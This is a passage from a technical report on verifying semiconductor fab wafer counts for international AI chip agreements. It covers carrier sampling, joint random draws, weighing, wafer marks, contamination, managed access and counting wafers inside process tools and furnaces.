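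Piepel and Brouns plan the sample for each group as if the entire goal quantity might come from that group. They show that an operator gains nothing by spreading a diversion over several groups, as long as inspectors act on a single false item. In the example fab, 10 false carriers in each group would have the same 5 percent chance of going undetected as 20 in one group.

Dividing the carriers into more groups adds almost none to the number inspectors must open, because each group's sample is proportional to its size. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI accelerators used about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. If a tenth of the example fab's product carriers held declared AI wafers, inspectors would open 67 of those 480 carriers and 601 of the other 4,320, again 668 in total. Inspectors worried only about the theft of declared AI wafers could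 stop after the 67. However, an operator could also list AI wafers as smartphone processors, so inspectors can't ignore the larger group.

### Drawing the carriers

The operator must not draw the sample. Each random draw has a 5 percent chance of missing all 20 false carriers, so an operator with a computer could repeat the draw until it missed them all, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Knowing a fair draw in advance would help the operator just as much, because staff could move the false wafers into carriers that inspectors would not open.

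The owner might not trust a draw by the inspectors alone, either. The two sides could instead use a public random number, as in the silo example, or hold a joint draw. The fab first lodges the root of its frozen list and numbers the carriers in a fixed order, for example by their tags. Each side then picks a secret number and gives the other its hash. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers, and a program that both sides have checked combines them to select the carriers. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits to its own number before seeing the other's. A fab that foresaw an unwelcome result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat a refusal as seriously as a denial of access. The IAEA lists both denial of access and an operator's failure to follow agreed sampling methods among its examples of possible anomalies.

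An operator who saw the full list of 668 carriers would have plenty of time to prepare the last ones. Inspectors could instead draw about 30 at a time, with new secret numbers for each batch, and keep those carriers in view until they open them.

Some shortcuts would weaken the sample. If inspectors open every seventh carrier on the list, an operator who knows the first can work out the rest. Opening everything on a few shelves saves walking but could miss all the false carriers if they are stored together. In Piepel and Brouns's example, suppose the 100 containers are on ten shelves of ten and the ten false ones fill one shelf. Inspectors who check two whole shelves have a 20 percent chance of finding them, compared with 90 percent if they check 20 containers chosen at random. Replacing an awkward carrier with an easier one would also weaken the sample. About a quarter of the carriers inspectors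 draw will be at tools, and an operator who knew that inspectors skipped these would keep the false ones there.

When staff bring a chosen carrier, inspectors must check that it is the right one. Shavit proposes starting each chip inspection by comparing the chip's serial number with the one requested. In a fab, inspectors would compare the carrier's tag and the marks inside it with the frozen list.

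### When a carrier does not match the list

Since most discrepancies have innocent causes, inspectors need a rule for closing them. A sensible rule would treat a difference as clerical if the fab can produce both the wafer, or identifiable remains of it, and a record of what happened made before the draw. An explanation entered later would not count. The table applies this rule to some likely cases.

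| What inspectors find | Possible clerical cause | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|
| The right wafers in the wrong slots | A tool returned them in a different order | Every mark is on the list for that carrier |
| A mark that differs by one character | A reader or a member of staff made a mistake | A second reading, and proof that no other wafer has that mark |
| Too few wafers | The MES missed a split or a breakage | The missing wafer or its pieces, and a log from the machine involved |
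| Too many wafers | The MES missed a merge | The extra wafer's entry elsewhere on the frozen list |
| A product wafer in a carrier declared empty | Staff parked it there during an experiment | Its entry on the product list, and a record of the move |

The fab might get 24 hours to close a case, since the wafer could be in a furnace for part of that time. Until then, inspectors would keep the carrier sealed or under watch. If the fab has not produced both the wafer and the record by the deadline, the case becomes a finding. One wafer is enough for a finding, because the balance in a fab should be zero. A finding would mean only that inspectors could not account for the wafer, and governments would still have to decide whether the fab had broken the agreement.

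Any unexplained wafer should also lead to a larger sample, which the IAEA calls a follow-up plan. Inspectors could first open every carrier that shared a product, shelf or sorter with the wafer, then draw another 668 from the 4,132 product carriers they had not yet opened. If 19 more whole carriers were false, the second draw would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Finding no other problems would suggest an isolated loss, though the original wafer would still be unexplained.

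Inspectors could instead agree to tolerate one false carrier and act only on the second. To keep the risk of missing 20 false carriers at 5 percent, they would then have to open about 1,040 carriers rather than 668. Piepel and Brouns recommend acting on the first defect in most cases, because inspectors can investigate a false alarm and continue sampling.

### Record errors and false alarms

The number of false alarms depends on the quality of the fab's ordinary records. The next table shows what inspectors would find in an honest fab if they made the 1,364 readings in the combined plan. The last column assumes that the fab can explain 99 percent of its errors. Errors in the number of wafers, which the slot maps would reveal, would add to these figures.

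| Wafers with a wrong mark on the list | Expected mismatches | Chance of at least one mismatch | Chance that at least one stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 74% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | Almost 100% | 13% |

The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm small, and gives 1 percent as an example. If every mismatch counted as an alarm, a fab would need fewer than one wrong mark among all 120,000 wafers to meet that standard. If only unexplained mismatches count, it can have nearly one wrong mark per 1,000 wafers. At one per 100, it would face a false alarm in about one of every eight counts, so it would need to improve its records before joining such a scheme.

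Too many mismatches can justify a larger sample even if the fab has explained them. At an error rate of one in 1,000, only about one count in 80 would turn up five or more, so a fifth mismatch would be a reasonable trigger. The threshold should depend on the fab's own error rate.

Inspectors can also accept explanations too readily. If they wrongly dismissed one in five of the false carriers they opened as clerical errors, a sample of 668 would have a 91 percent chance of exposing at least one of the 20 false carriers, instead of 95 percent. They would have to open about 835 product carriers to get back to 95 percent.

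## Opening a carrier and identifying its wafers

The combined plan for the example fab's product carriers calls for 668 slot maps and 1,364 wafer readings. Nobody would collect these by opening FOUPs by hand. A full carrier weighs seven to nine kilograms, and the air in the room is much dirtier than the air inside the tools. *Humidity Control for Front Opening Unified Pod after Opening Its Door* (2018) describes experiments in an ISO class 6 cleanroom, where the station that opened the FOUP had its own class 2 enclosure. Each class allows ten times as many particles as the one below, so the room's air could hold 10,000 times as many as the enclosure's. A person leaning over the wafers would add more particles. Damage could also be expensive. Around 2001, Bonora and Feindel assumed that an average lot was worth $200,000, and one lot of AI processors is worth far more today.

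The fab sends the carrier, a FOUP, to a sorter. The load port clamps the FOUP against an opening in the sorter's wall, unlatches the door and draws it inside, where fans blow filtered air downwards. A sensor then maps the slots. Balluff's *Reliable wafer mapping* describes a common design in which a light beam crosses the fork-shaped gripper at the end of the robot arm. The gripper reaches just far enough into the FOUP for the wafers' edges to interrupt the beam as the gripper moves down, and the control system counts the interruptions.

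If inspectors also want to identify a wafer, the robot takes it to an aligner, which turns it until the notch in its edge is at a known angle and its identifying mark is under a camera. After the camera reads the mark, the robot returns the wafer to its slot and the port closes the carrier door. Inspectors can watch through a window and on a screen. Many process tools have similar equipment at the front, so if the sorters are busy, inspectors may be able to use the load port of a tool that has a camera.

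### What each check can prove

The checks below go from the least to the most intrusive.

| Check | What happens to the wafers | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking through the shell | The carrier stays closed | There are objects in the slots | They may not be wafers |
| Weighing | The carrier stays closed | The contents weigh as much as the declared wafers | Some may be dummies |
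| Slot map | The door opens, but the wafers stay in place | Which slots hold something shaped like a wafer | Some may be dummies |
| Reading marks | A robot takes each wafer to a camera | The wafers are the ones on the list, unless the marks are forged | They may carry an undeclared product |
| Examining the pattern | A camera or microscope records part of the front | The wafer matches a reference for the declared product | The reference may be false, or the image too coarse |

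Looking through the shell is rarely useful. Entegris, which makes wafer carriers, advertises a FOUP that shields its contents from white light, and such a shell may be too dark to see through. In their patent application *Methods and apparatus for mapping carrier contents*, Elliott and Shah (2006) propose carriers with windows, so that light beams can map the slots while the door is shut. A fab without such carriers would have to replace thousands of its own to get a slot map that any load port can already provide.

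A slot map is more reliable, but other objects in the slots can easily make it wrong. In the humidity experiments, the researchers mounted their sensors on aluminium frames 302 millimetres across and slid them into the FOUP's slots. A mapping sensor would probably have counted the frames as wafers.

### Weighing a carrier

A new 300-millimetre wafer is 0.775 millimetres thick. Its volume is π × 15² × 0.0775, or 54.8 cubic centimetres, and silicon has a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, so the wafer weighs about 128 grams. Twenty-five of them weigh 3.2 kilograms. This is close to the 3.1-kilogram difference between the empty and loaded weights on the Entegris carrier's data sheet, which are 4.2 and 7.3 kilograms.

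Inspectors could detect one missing wafer by weighing a carrier only if they knew its empty weight. Another Entegris model weighs 5.4 kilograms, and the difference of 1.2 kilograms is more than the weight of nine wafers. Carriers of the same model differ much less. MSE Supplies' *MSE PRO 12 Inch Wafer Front Opening Unified Pod (FOUP)* lists an empty weight of 4.57 kilograms, plus or minus 0.05. With 25 wafers, it would weigh between 7.71 and 7.81 kilograms, and with 24, between 7.58 and 7.68. The ranges don't overlap, but they are only about 30 grams apart. If all the wafers in a lot were seven microns thinner than standard, the gap would disappear.

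The fab could solve this by weighing each FOUP after washing and storing the result with its tag number. The wafers would then be the main source of uncertainty. Even if all 25 were 20 microns too thin, the total would be about 80 grams short, less than the weight of one wafer. Processing also changes the weight. Wilby (2011), in *Semiconductor Wafer Monitoring Apparatus and Method*, gives an upper figure of 650 milligrams per wafer for a typical single step, or 16 grams for a full carrier. These changes can accumulate over a long route, so inspectors would do best to compare a lot with other lots at the same step.

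Wilby's patent application describes a scale that weighs loaded FOUPs to check whether a process step added or removed the right amount of material. The scale has to correct for air buoyancy because it measures changes of milligrams. Counting wafers doesn't require that precision, since a one percent change in air density would alter a FOUP's apparent weight by about half a gram, far less than a wafer weighs.

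The main advantage of weighing carriers is speed. Wilby expects a scale to handle more than 120 FOUPs an hour, whereas a typical measuring tool handles three to five if it has to take out and measure every wafer. Ten scales could weigh all 6,000 of the example fab's carriers in five hours. Inspectors would no longer depend on a sample to find emptied carriers, and an operator would have to replace each missing wafer with something of the right weight.

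Some fabs may already have suitable sensors. *Transport vehicle*, a patent from the transport-system maker Daifuku, describes an overhead vehicle with load cells in the claws that grip the carrier. The vehicle compares the measured weight with stored values for different numbers of wafers, so that it can travel more slowly when the carrier isn't empty. *Apparatus and system for detecting wafer damage* (Chen, Lin and Peng, 2019), a TSMC patent, describes a weight sensor in the lifter that dips wafers into chemical tanks. The sensor triggers an alarm if a wafer is broken or missing. Patents don't show that fabs use these designs, so inspectors would have to ask each fab. If the example fab's vehicles did weigh their loads, the fab would have about 11 readings a day for each lot, and inspectors could test the sensors with a carrier of known weight.

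Weighing cannot expose a dummy wafer, because a dummy of the standard thickness weighs the same as a new product wafer.

### The marks on a wafer

The standard machine-readable mark on a 300-millimetre wafer is a small grid of dots on its back. SEMI first published the specification, T7, in 1997, on the assumption that a laser makes the dots one at a time. According to Barcodesoft, which sells software for generating the code, the grid has eight rows and 32 columns and measures one millimetre by four. It holds an eight-character wafer number, two characters for the supplier and two check characters. The code also has error correction, so a camera should very rarely make an undetected error in a single character. If a mark on the frozen list differs from the wafer's by one character, somebody probably typed the list entry by hand.

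Wafers usually also carry a line of human-readable text. According to a manual for Cognex wafer readers, reproduced in ManualsOnline's *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, both marks go on the back and the 12-character text is optional. In a later press release, in Vision Systems Design's *Cognex wafer reader has double the processing power* (2012), Cognex says every 300-millimetre wafer carries both. SEMI has a separate specification, M12, for text on the front, and some fabs engrave their own lot and wafer numbers there.

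The wafer supplier assigns the number in the T7 code, so the mark should exist before the wafer reaches the fab. The supplier will also have its own delivery lists, which inspectors could use to establish which marks the fab might have. They could then ask the fab to account for each one as unused stock, WIP, a test wafer, scrap or a shipment. A wafer whose mark is on no delivery list would need an explanation even if the fab had declared it.

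The marks have to survive months of coating, etching and polishing. Barcodesoft's *Semiconductor industry and back-surface marking on silicon wafers* gives a typical depth of 12 to 25 microns for engraved marks, which is deep compared with most of the films a fab deposits. When Samsung decided to fit Cognex readers in all its chip plants in Hwasung, South Korea, Cognex's chief executive told Vision Systems Design that the readers could reliably read wafers at any stage of manufacturing. Cognex's 2012 press release is more cautious, saying that the software tries the T7 code first, reads the text instead if processing has degraded the code too much, and uses image filters to recover some of the marks it still can't read.

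Most marks therefore probably stay readable, but there seems to be no independent figure for the failure rate. Inspectors should separately count the wafers whose marks the sorter did not read. Staff may enter the identities of these wafers by hand, or the software may infer them from the slots, and in either case the sorter's report only repeats what is already in the records.

Some of the newest processes remove the mark. To put power wiring on the back of a chip, the fab bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer and grinds away nearly all of the original silicon. The MES must then link the original mark to the mark on the second wafer, and inspectors would need to see that link in the records. Bonding also roughly doubles the weight until grinding is finished, so the 128-gram rule would not apply to these lots.

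Forging a wafer's mark is harder than writing a new carrier tag, but possible. A dummy wafer normally has its own mark, which a forger would have to grind off before engraving another. Grinding 25 microns off the whole back would make the wafer about four grams lighter. The lower weight would be weak evidence on its own, since fabs often polish and reuse test wafers, which also makes them thinner. The front is more revealing, because a blank dummy has no circuit pattern.

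The T7 code identifies only the blank wafer and its supplier, so even a genuine mark does not show which chip the fab is making.

### Checking the pattern

After the first few lithography steps, a coarse image of the wafer's front is usually enough to show the size of its dies. About 60 dies the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, compared with more than 600 dies of 100 square millimetres, a plausible size for a smartphone processor. A camera that records only the grid of dies, and no circuitry, could therefore expose an AI wafer declared as a smartphone wafer. It could not tell an AI processor from a graphics or network chip of the same size, and it would miss AI processors assembled from several small dies.

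To match a wafer's pattern to a product, inspectors need a reference image of each product at every stage where they might find it, because a half-finished wafer shows only its latest layers. Wafers that haven't reached their first lithography step have no pattern to compare. The example fab starts about 1,300 wafers a day, so each day between a wafer's start and that step adds about 1,300 wafers that inspectors can't check this way.

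The fab could cheat by supplying an AI processor's image as the reference for a smartphone chip, so inspectors would have to connect the reference to a finished product. They could choose a lot at random, record its pattern at several stages, follow it under seal to the end of the line and have a laboratory test the chips. If the chips were smartphone processors, the recorded images would be a reliable reference for other lots.

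Proposals for AI agreements already include tests of finished chips, mainly to check that security features are present and intact. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors check a few randomly selected chips against the intended design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would test about one in 1,000 finished devices and image at least some of them in great detail. They calculate that this rate would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Sampling at the same rate would almost certainly select at least one of the roughly 15,000 H100s in the goal quantity. But if the fab had declared them as smartphone chips, inspectors would find them only if they also sampled smartphone chips.

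A detailed image would reveal more than a count needs. It could show a competitor how the designer arranged the chip's processing units and memory, and close-ups could show how small the fab can make its features. A comparison device could keep the images inside and report only "match" or "no match". Arms control researchers have designed equipment like this for nuclear warheads, because the owners want to keep warhead designs secret from inspectors. Both sides would have to trust the device, and nobody appears to have built one for unfinished wafers.

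### Contamination and handling damage

A fab's most immediate objection is that every opening puts wafers at risk. The best-documented danger is moisture, which can oxidise or corrode the copper wiring. In humidity experiments, researchers dried a FOUP to almost zero relative humidity and opened it in an enclosure at about 43 percent relative humidity. With no protection for the first three minutes, humidity in the FOUP reached 40 to 42 percent within four minutes.

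The researchers lowered the humidity considerably by blowing dry air into the FOUP, which fabs call purging, and across the opening as an air curtain. The best combination kept the average humidity at 1.3 percent, but it needed 250 litres a minute through the FOUP. According to the study, fabs generally stay at or below 130 because strong flows can shake the wafers and stir up particles. With porous tubes in the FOUP, a flow of 80 litres a minute there and 220 for the curtain still kept the average to about 7 percent. The FOUP was nearly empty during these tests, and air may flow differently around 25 wafers.

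Opening a carrier can also add particles to its wafers. *Evaluation methodology for 300mm wafer carrier performance* (Niebeling, 2000) gives the limits that Entegris set for its carriers. Opening and closing the door should add fewer than 0.009 particles per wafer, or fewer than 0.05 if a robot also takes the wafer out and puts it back. If 668 full carriers just met these limits, the combined plan would add about 206 particles to 16,700 wafers. Even if each particle ruined a die, the loss would be roughly 0.02 percent of the million H100-sized dies on those wafers. However, the limits cover only particles larger than 0.09 microns, and smaller ones can damage today's chips.

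In tests at Hitachi, Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2000) found that contamination increased with the number of particles in the air outside the enclosure and fell when the door opened more slowly. The wafer in the top slot was by far the most contaminated. Inspectors could therefore ask for a slow door setting and keep away from the port while it is open.

According to Entegris' *Yield Advantages Through Maintaining and Upgrading FOUP Populations*, a FOUP in advanced processor manufacturing docks at 100 to 200 tools and may stand open for up to 30 minutes at a time. Opening it once more for inspection would add at most one percent to the number of openings, so the added risk should usually be small. For a lot at a sensitive step or close to a queue-time limit, inspectors could seal the carrier and open it after the next step.

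Handling damage is a smaller problem if inspectors never touch the wafers. The fab's staff would run the fab's own sorter, and only the 1,364 wafers in the plan would leave their slots. Assuming the robot breaks one wafer in every 100,000 transfers, the chance of breaking at least one during the count would be about 1.4 percent. An agreement could provide compensation for any damage.

### Protecting customers' secrets

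Reading a wafer's identity does not have to reveal the chip's design. The T7 code is on the back of the wafer and the circuits are on the front, so a camera below the wafer can read the code without seeing the circuits. If the fab's own mark is on the front, a metal plate with a small window can hide everything else. The screen can also leave out customer names and lot details.

Using the fab's sorter protects the wafers, but the fab controls the software and could make it display the mark from the list instead of the one on the wafer. Inspectors could check for this by bringing a few clean wafers whose marks only they know and mixing them into the sequence. They could also insist on seeing the live camera image of the mark, with the rest of the wafer masked.

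A reader supplied by the inspectors would provide better evidence, if the fab allowed one inside. It could be built into a wafer carrier, as a measuring instrument already has been. *M-FOUP SYSTEM performance in a semiconductor process control* (Lifshitz, Alhasawi and colleagues, 2023) describes a modified carrier with its own power supply and an optical instrument above one of the slots. GlobalFoundries, a large chip manufacturer, was evaluating the system, according to *Conducting a metrology measurement using M-FOUP system in fab environment* (Lifshitz, Wood and colleagues). Inspectors could instead put a camera below the slot. The sorter would place one wafer at a time in the carrier, which would record the wafer's mark without connecting to the fab's network.

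The fab would reasonably worry about hidden sensors in such a device. Inspectors could bring several identical readers and let the fab pick one for the count and take another apart to inspect it. The reader used for the count would then stay in the building under a joint seal, and only the list of marks would leave.

Existing treaties allow this kind of compromise, known as managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected country may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access, also allows managed access to protect commercial secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites inspections that confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles. Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia,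 the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape.

Scher and colleagues make similar allowances for sensitive data centres, where foreign inspectors might have less physical access in exchange for more automated checks. In a fab, this could mean reading every sampled mark automatically but examining the pattern on only a few wafers. If the fab covered the fronts completely, inspectors could still confirm which wafers were present, but they would have to rely on tests of the finished chips to find out what the fab had made.

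## Accounting for wafers inside process tools

A sorter can read a lot's wafers only if they are in their carrier. Of the 668 product carriers that inspectors sample in the example fab, about a quarter, or 167, will be at tools, and many of these will be missing some or all of their wafers. Those wafers may be inside the tool, or they may have left the fab weeks ago. Wafers inside running tools are the fab's in-process inventory, the nuclear term for material that nobody can directly count or measure at the cutoff.

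### Where the wafers are

Many etching and deposition tools process wafers in a vacuum. Each wafer enters through a load lock, a small chamber that the tool pumps empty of air, and a robot then moves it to a process chamber. *ReflecSched* (2025), a study of scheduling methods, describes a tool with five chambers around a two-armed robot. The robot has to remove each wafer as soon as its process ends, because the surface of a wafer left in the chamber may oxidise or pick up contamination. The tool therefore holds few wafers, usually one in each chamber and one or two in transit. Load locks can raise the number if they hold many wafers. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes load locks that each hold a whole lot of 25, so two of them could contain 50 wafers.

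Process times vary widely, but suppose each of the five chambers takes ten minutes per wafer and the transfers in and out take another two. The tool then finishes a wafer every two minutes, has six inside at any moment, and takes an hour to process a full lot. An inspector can see the FOUP on the load port but not the wafers in the chambers.

In lithography, the scanner is connected to a track, which coats the wafers and develops them after exposure. *Models of Clustered Photolithography Tools for Fab-Level Simulation* (Park, Park and Morrison, 2017) describes a system with four load ports, four groups of track modules and a buffer for up to 16 wafers in front of the scanner. Two or more lots can be inside at once. The scanner itself holds only a few wafers. *A Novel Simulation Methodology for Modeling Cluster Tools* (Cimren, Havey and Kim, 2013) lists an aligner at the entrance, two chucks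 that hold wafers during alignment and exposure, and an exit unit. If the whole system processes 100 wafers an hour and each stays for 20 minutes, it has about 33 inside, which is more than a full FOUP, and panels hide nearly all of them.

A batch furnace holds far more wafers. *Thermal Processing*, an article from around 2000 by Helms, Herring and other engineers at a furnace maker, gives a typical load of 100 product wafers, which stand in a quartz rack called a boat. Some furnaces have two boats, so that one can cool and unload while the other is being heated. The article puts typical runs in older furnaces at four to six hours, and high-temperature runs at up to about ten.

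Furnaces also store FOUPs inside. JTEKT's *Vertical furnace* lists a model that processes up to 100 wafers at a time and holds 16 FOUPs. *Method and apparatus for processing substrates* (Matsunaga, Teramoto and colleagues, 2005) describes a transfer device that moves FOUPs from the outer stage to shelves and later to the port where the tool unloads them. The empty FOUPs wait there for their wafers. In the furnace described in *Heat Treatment Apparatus and Dummy Substrate Processing Method* (2022), a wall separates the FOUPs from a nitrogen-filled area where a robot handles the wafers. Inspectors therefore cannot see the boat, and they may not see the FOUPs either.

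A wet bench cleans or etches wafers in a row of liquid tanks. Wright, Shopbell and colleagues (2002) simulated a fab in *Effects of Metrology Load Port Buffering in Automated 300mm Factories*, with wet benches that process two lots at a time and have room for ten lots at the tool. If each lot has 25 wafers and two batches are in different tanks, 100 wafers are inside. A batch might take 45 minutes, though this is an assumption. Where a bench has windows, inspectors may be able to see rows of wafers, but they could not read the marks.

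### How many wafers are inside

Some of the 30,000 wafers at the example fab's tools are in carriers rather than inside the machines. To estimate how many are inside, the table divides an invented route of 1,000 steps among the main types of tool. The fab starts about 55.6 wafers an hour, so by Little's law each hour a wafer spends inside tools over its whole route adds about that many wafers to the number inside.

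| Tool | Wafers inside one tool | Time inside per visit | Visits per wafer | Wafers inside all such tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tool | 6 | 12 minutes | 180 | 2,000 |
| Scanner and track | 33 | 20 minutes | 81 | 1,500 |
| Batch furnace | 100 to 200 | 6 hours | 21 | 7,000 |
| Wet bench | 100 | 45 minutes | 96 | 4,000 |
| All others | A few | Under 1 minute on average | 622 | 500 |
| Total | | 270 hours over the route | 1,000 | 15,000 |

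The average for the other tools is low because many of them measure only two or three wafers from a lot. The six hours for a furnace include loading, cooling and unloading. Cimren and colleagues, who worked at the memory maker Micron, also put a product's route at about 1,000 steps, but the division of those steps among tools is a guess chosen to give round numbers.

On these assumptions, half of the 30,000 wafers are in carriers, either on load ports or in the stores inside furnaces. They may be waiting for the tool or for the rest of their lot. In one of Wright and colleagues' simulations, finished lots also stayed on the load port until the next tool was free or their current tool needed the space. Inspectors can check the wafers on load ports immediately with a slot map, and those in a furnace's store as soon as the furnace brings the FOUP to a port.

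The main difficulty is the other 15,000 wafers. Furnaces and wet benches hold 11,000 of them, although these tools account for only 117 of the 1,000 visits.

### The tool's own record

Most of these tools should be able to report which wafers they contain. SEMI's *Specification for Substrate Tracking* (E90) sets out how a tool keeps information on each wafer and each location that can hold one. Fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers have widely adopted E90, according to SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224, Specification for Substrate Tracking*, a 2026 proposal to amend the standard.

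For the wafer in slot 12 of a FOUP at the vacuum tool, the record might show that it left the slot at 05:52, entered chamber 3 at 05:53, left the chamber at 06:03 and returned to slot 12 at 06:04, so at a 06:00 cutoff it was in chamber 3. The record also includes the wafer's processing state, which changes from "needs processing" to "in process" and then to "processing complete".

The 2026 proposal points out that "in process" covers a wafer's whole stay in the tool, even if it visits several chambers, so the fab's central computer cannot determine from the state alone which treatments are finished. SEMI's committee is considering optional states for each chamber and plans a ballot in January 2027. This gap matters little for a count, because inspectors need a wafer's location, not its stage of treatment.

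A count could also be wrong because of how E90 tracks places that hold a whole batch, such as a furnace boat. According to another SEMI document, such a place could keep the status "unoccupied" during loading until the last wafer arrived. The same problem occurred in reverse during unloading. A list based on this status could therefore omit up to 99 wafers from a load of 100. SEMI has revised the standard several times in recent years and may have corrected the flaw, but older tools may still run older software. Inspectors should ask for the location of each wafer instead of relying on this status.

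Agreement between the tool and the MES is weak evidence that either is correct, because the MES often gets its information from the tool. *Sub Material Tracking E90*, part of Critical Manufacturing's documentation for its MES, describes a setup in which the MES records that a wafer has started or finished processing when the tool reports it. A false report from the tool would therefore create a matching false entry in the MES.

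Inspectors can also check the record against the tool's drawings and chamber logs. The drawings show how many wafers fit inside, so an operator could not plausibly claim that 12 missing wafers were inside a tool with room for eight. Each chamber should also have logs of its valves, gas flows and heating, and these should show activity whenever the record lists a wafer there.

The recorded times should also be plausible. According to Cimetrix, events from E90 and a related standard, E157, are enough to chart each wafer's movements and processing from start to finish, though it wrote in 2017 that fabs' practice lagged behind the standards. Park and colleagues fitted a model to a log of this kind from a real lithography system, and the model reproduced the average time that lots spent inside to within about 3 percent. Simpler models that ignored the overlap between lots were wrong by about 50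 percent. The researchers tested all the models on the same data they had used to fit them, so the errors would probably be larger on new data. But inspectors would need much less accuracy to notice a wafer recorded as spending two hours in a 20-minute process.

The most direct test is to have the fab submit the tool records with its frozen list, then pick some tools at random and check whether the predicted wafers come out.

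### Four ways to count them

The quickest option is to accept the tool record. This takes almost no work, but it means trusting the record for 15,000 wafers, 30 times the goal quantity of 500. An operator who had removed 500 wafers would need to falsify the records of only a few dozen tools. The tests above would make this harder, but none of them involves seeing a wafer.

Inspectors could instead ask the fab to stop loading each tool and let it finish the wafers inside. Those wafers would end up in carriers, where inspectors could count them. This gives strong evidence, since any wafer that appears later must have been hidden. Inspectors would still have to wait for furnace runs to end, and the fab would lose output while its tools stood idle.

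A third option lets production continue. Inspectors watch a tool's load ports from the cutoff and record every wafer that goes in or out. Any wafer that comes out without their having seen it go in was inside at the cutoff. They have to watch the incoming carriers too, or the operator could load replacements for missing wafers at 08:00 and present them as returning wafers at 09:00. Cameras could cover the ports, and seals on the service doors would show whether anyone had used another way in.

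The last option is to count during maintenance, when staff have emptied and opened the tool. Inspectors can then look inside and compare the interior with the drawings, but they may have to wait a long time. Helms and colleagues write that fabs generally change the tubes of one type of furnace every three to six months, and often service another type only once a year. The operator also knows the dates in advance. Maintenance visits are a good way to look for hidden spaces, but they are too infrequent for the main count.

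For a routine count, watching the ports seems the best compromise. Inspectors could also choose a few tools at random and have the fab run them until they are empty.

### Watching a vacuum tool and a furnace

Suppose the vacuum tool took the first wafer of a lot from its FOUP at 05:30 and has taken another every two minutes since. By the 06:00 cutoff, ten wafers have returned, six are inside and nine have not yet left the FOUP. The six come out between 06:02 and 06:12. A slot map at 06:12 would show only 19 wafers, because the tool would by then have taken in six of the remaining nine. Inspectors can follow the wafers individually for 12 minutes, or wait until 06:30, when all 25 are back. The tool will have started the next lot from another load port by then, so it doesn't have to be emptied for the count.

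The furnace in this example takes longer, at five hours per run, and has two boats. One run ended at 05:30 and the next began immediately. At the cutoff, 100 wafers are being heated on one boat and 100 are on the other, which has just cooled.

| Time | What happens | Wafers still to return |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Cutoff | 200 |
| 06:30 | The robot has put the cooled wafers back into four FOUPs | 100 |
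| 10:00 | The robot starts loading the next 100 wafers onto the free boat | 100 |
| 10:30 | The run ends, and the boats change places | 100 |
| 11:30 | The second group has cooled and is back in four FOUPs | 0 |

The next 100 wafers were in FOUPs inside the furnace's store at the cutoff. Inspectors have until 10:00 to check them there. Otherwise they will have to wait until about 16:30, when the wafers return from their own run.

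The watch must last as long as the longest time a wafer could stay in a tool. A ten-hour run that started just before the cutoff would end at about 16:00, and its wafers would be back in their FOUPs by 17:00. If the fab had already loaded the second boat for another ten-hour run, those wafers would not return until about 03:00 the next morning. The fab could avoid this delay by leaving the second boat empty until after the cutoff.

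Most of the uncertainty disappears much sooner. With the assumed times, only the 7,000 furnace wafers would still be inside at 07:00. If furnace runs were spread evenly and every wafer stayed for six hours, about 3,500 would remain at 09:00 and none at noon.

To check the list, inspectors would need to wait only for the 167 sampled carriers at tools, and only about 39 of those would have their wafers inside furnaces. To look for undeclared wafers, inspectors would choose some tools at random and account for everything that came out. They could use the slot map to count the returning wafers, then send the carriers to a sorter for the planned readings.

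### Why waiting works better for wafers than for uranium

IAEA inspectors may have to wait more than a year to see the fuel in a sealed reactor core. Inspectors in a fab would rarely have to wait that long to see the wafers inside a tool, since most tools return their wafers within an hour and nearly all do within a day.

The operator of a running centrifuge plant has to estimate how much uranium was inside at the cutoff. Waiting for that uranium to come out does not help, because it comes out mixed with gas that entered later, and nobody can tell the two apart.

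A wafer comes out of a tool in one piece with the same mark, so inspectors can match it to the 06:00 list even if they first see it in the afternoon. While they wait, an estimate would be useful only as a check on the tool's record. This matching does not work for dummy wafers that stay in furnaces or product wafers stuck in broken tools.

### Dummy wafers that stay in the furnace

Fabs use dummy wafers to fill gaps in a furnace boat. They also put dummies near its ends in every run, because gas and heat behave differently there. In *Substrate Processing Method*, a patent for a furnace design, Tometsuka (2009) expects dummies to make up about 30 percent of the boat. In this design, the dummies are made of quartz and are stored inside the furnace between runs. The furnace can also clean them, so they may go through many runs without coming out.

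At that proportion, a boat with 100 product wafers would also hold about 43 dummies. Furnaces in the example fab would have to process 28,000 wafers a day, counting each visit separately. With five-hour runs of 100 wafers, that would take 58 furnaces running continuously, or perhaps 70 in practice. Those 70 furnaces would contain about 3,000 dummies, or more if they stored spare sets. Monitoring the load ports would not account for these dummies.

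Dummy wafers matter because an operator could hide product wafers among them. A furnace's internal store has slots of the right size and stays closed during normal production, so the operator could keep 25 undeclared wafers there on the day of the count and return them to their FOUP after the inspectors left.

The fab should therefore list the dummies in each furnace separately. It may already have much of the information. Tometsuka's design counts how often the dummies have been used, and Sonar, Shinde and Teh (2013), in *Automation*, describe how GlobalFoundries manages filler wafers by their number of runs and the thickness of the film built up on them. The fab would need to explain any wafer listed as a dummy that has no history of runs.

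Inspectors could also have the fab bring out the dummies between runs, when they are back in the furnace's store. If 500 product wafers were hidden 25 to a furnace, they would be in 20 of the 70 furnaces. By the sampling formula, inspectors would have to check ten furnaces for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group. If each store had room for 50 hidden wafers, the wafers could be in only ten furnaces, and inspectors would have to check 19.

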